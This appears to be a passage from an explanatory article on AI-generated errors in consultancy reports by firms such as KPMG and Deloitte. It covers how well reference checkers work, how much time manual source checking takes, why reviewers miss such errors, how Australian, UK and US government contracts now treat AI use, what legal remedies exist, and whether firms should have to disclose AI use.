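The five reference checkers that Badalova and Mayr tested compare titles, authors, dates and identifiers with records of published work, but don't test whether a source supports a claim. They rely mainly on academic databases, which don't list supermarket press releases, so they would probably flag all three of these references.

A tool that searches the open web, as GPTZero's does, could find the pages. It would then flag the REWE and Sun Life references for their incorrect titles, although these are the two case studies that are mostly sound. It could easily pass the Hepsiburada reference, because its title is correct.

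Software is still useful for steps 1 and 2, especially for long lists. A language model can also attempt step 3, but a person has to check that it has the right page and review its answers. No reference checker would examine KPMG's claim that the Emirates chatbot Sara can change flights, because the claim has no reference.

### How much work is it?

If the first three steps took 15 minutes per reference, checking 45 references would take about 11 hours. At 30 minutes each, it would take about three working days. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has timed the steps.

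KPMG could have shared the work among its national firms, whose staff read the local languages. Most countries had two or three references, so each firm would have needed 45 minutes or less.

The check is quickest for the writer, who should already have the page open. Someone else starting from one of KPMG's endnotes has to search for it first. If writers save the web address and supporting passage for every claim, a colleague can repeat step 3 without searching. This second check is useful because a writer who misread a source once may misread it again.

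Step 4 takes longer, since KPMG would have had to contact dozens of organisations and wait for replies. It could have limited this step to claims about working systems that outsiders can't see, such as those at UBS. KPMG could probably have found someone to ask at some companies without difficulty, because it notes that its study includes audit clients.

### Why do reviewers skip it?

Eleven hours of checking is very little for a firm of KPMG's size, so the time required doesn't by itself explain much about why the errors were missed. Ghani, an accounting manager, blames automation bias, the tendency to assume that a computer's output is right. Ghani adds that firms designed their reviews to find human mistakes, such as wrong calculations and misjudgments. A reviewer used to looking for those mistakes might check that the argument makes sense but not that a plausible title belongs to a real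 page.

This is a reasonable explanation, but Ghani cites no study of how reviewers behave and has no inside knowledge of the KPMG review. Deloitte Australia's account of its own errors is better evidence. Its staff reviewed the AI's output and still caught only some of the mistakes, so telling staff to review is not enough. It is unclear from the account whether the staff trusted the tool too much or ran out of time.

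Ghani also lists the minimum that a review of an AI-assisted report should cover. Some items, such as standard prompts, approved tools and labels on AI-written passages, make the use of AI more orderly but wouldn't reveal a false statement about UBS. The two that could are checking sources by hand and testing whether the figures are consistent.

Time pressure probably also plays a part. Firms use AI partly to save hours, and checking its output uses up some of the hours saved. Clients can add to the pressure. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel* (2026), a guide for Australian agencies that hire consultants, warns that excluding AI could increase delivery time and costs. An agency that expects AI to make the work cheaper may leave the consultant less time to check it.

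Governments also struggle to keep a human in the AI loop. An IT official at the US Department of Agriculture holds that cuts make it untenable, as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*.

### What governments changed in their contracts

Australia had model contract terms on AI before anyone noticed Deloitte's errors. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) described them on 1 July 2025, the month Deloitte delivered its final report. Under the terms, a supplier had to get the buyer's approval before using AI, check the AI's output and keep records, but agencies could choose whether to include them.

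In November 2025, a month after Deloitte's apology, the government published the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Plan for the Australian Public Service*. According to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*, the plan would require firms on two government panels (lists of approved suppliers) to declare any planned use of AI when quoting for work. New model clauses would also make clear that consultants remain fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI.

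On the two panels, the agency either consents to a supplier's use of AI or refuses it, according to an email from Australia's Department of Finance. If the agency consents, the supplier must say which systems it will use and how. The supplier may then use only the systems the agency has approved, and must check their output and keep detailed records.

The Deloitte case probably sped up these changes, but most of the ideas were already in the model terms. The new rules would not necessarily have prevented the errors. Deloitte had permission to use AI on computer code and then also used it on citations. The "quality assurance checks" requested in the email are not defined, so an agency that wants someone to open every source should say so when it orders the work. The duty to keep records may be more useful, because investigators could then establish how an error arose.

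Suppliers also risk losing future work. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reports that the finance department was reviewing Deloitte's status as an approved supplier. For a firm with many government clients, losing that status would cost far more than a partial refund.

Other governments have gone less far or moved later. The UK Government's *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* says only that buyers "may wish to require" suppliers to declare AI use. In the United States, the General Services Administration issued an AI policy for new contracts in October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

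### Do any of these rules cover free reports?

No contract required these checks, because *Total Experience* had no client. Australia's code of conduct for government suppliers also depends on a contract. In a response to a Senate inquiry into consulting firms, the Australian Government (2025) says the code binds suppliers "while under contract with the Commonwealth".

Professional ethics come closer to requiring such checks. The same response lists the principles of APES 110, the ethical code for Australian accountants, which include integrity and professional competence. Accountants have these duties even without a government client. But KPMG did not name the people who wrote the case studies, and they may not be accountants. Professional regulators may also decline to act, as Newfoundland and Labrador's did over Deloitte's health plan.

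Audit regulators are less likely to help, since they mainly supervise audits and a customer survey is not an audit. In its 2025 response, the government said a Treasury review would further examine how accounting, auditing and consulting firms regulate themselves. The Senate committee had reported in June 2024, before any of the AI cases, and its inquiry followed PwC's leak of confidential tax plans.

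KPMG's own AI guidelines were therefore the most direct rules that applied to the report.

### What can a misdescribed company or a misled reader do?

A company that a report misdescribes can ask for a correction, as UBS planned to do, or talk to the press. Suing would be harder. In England, a business suing for defamation must show that the statement caused serious financial loss or is likely to. KPMG's flattering description of UBS is unlikely to have caused any. None of the four organisations that disputed KPMG's claims is known to have sued.

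To win a negligence claim in England, a reader who bought an AI system because of the report would have to show that KPMG owed them a duty of care, and courts are reluctant to find that a publisher owes one to the public at large. A claim might be easier in Australia, where the law prohibits misleading conduct in business even without a contract. In either country, the reader would have to prove that the false example caused their loss, which would be hard for a manager who had also read vendors' brochures and spoken to competitors.

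### Should firms have to disclose their use of AI?

One reason to disclose AI use is that clients often can't see it. The law firm HWL Ebsworth warns in its slides *Rethinking contracts in the AI era* (2026) that AI use "may not be obvious from the final deliverable". A client who knows that AI wrote the reference list can check it more closely or refuse to accept it, an opportunity Deloitte's client in Australia did not have.

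One objection to requiring disclosure of AI use is that a false statement about UBS is equally false whether a consultant or a chatbot wrote it. The law firm Lander & Rogers argues that suppliers should be fully accountable for their output whatever the transparency rules, and notes that more reporting adds time and expense for both sides. Disclosure may also be of little use to readers. According to HWL Ebsworth, AI now routinely helps with research, finding sources and writing reports. If every report carries the same notice, readers will learn to ignore it.

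Approval rules can become too broad for similar reasons. For example, a consultant could need written permission before asking a chatbot for background reading. Mallesons' *The DTA's model AI clauses* advises agencies to consider how the Australian terms will work in practice before copying them.

A narrower rule would require disclosure only where it matters, as Australia's finance department does for its own staff, according to Digital Watch's *Australian Finance Department releases internal AI guidance*. Staff must disclose AI use if, for example, the content strongly influences a decision, readers could mistake it for human work, or no subject expert has reviewed it. If GPTZero is right about how KPMG's case studies were produced, they would meet at least the last two conditions. But a firm that forgets to review a report may not remember to disclose that either.

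Accountability for accuracy is the stronger principle, but it works only if someone can find the errors. Requiring free reports to print a working web address beside every source would probably help readers more than a notice about AI. The addresses in EY's loyalty report, for instance, helped expose its false references.
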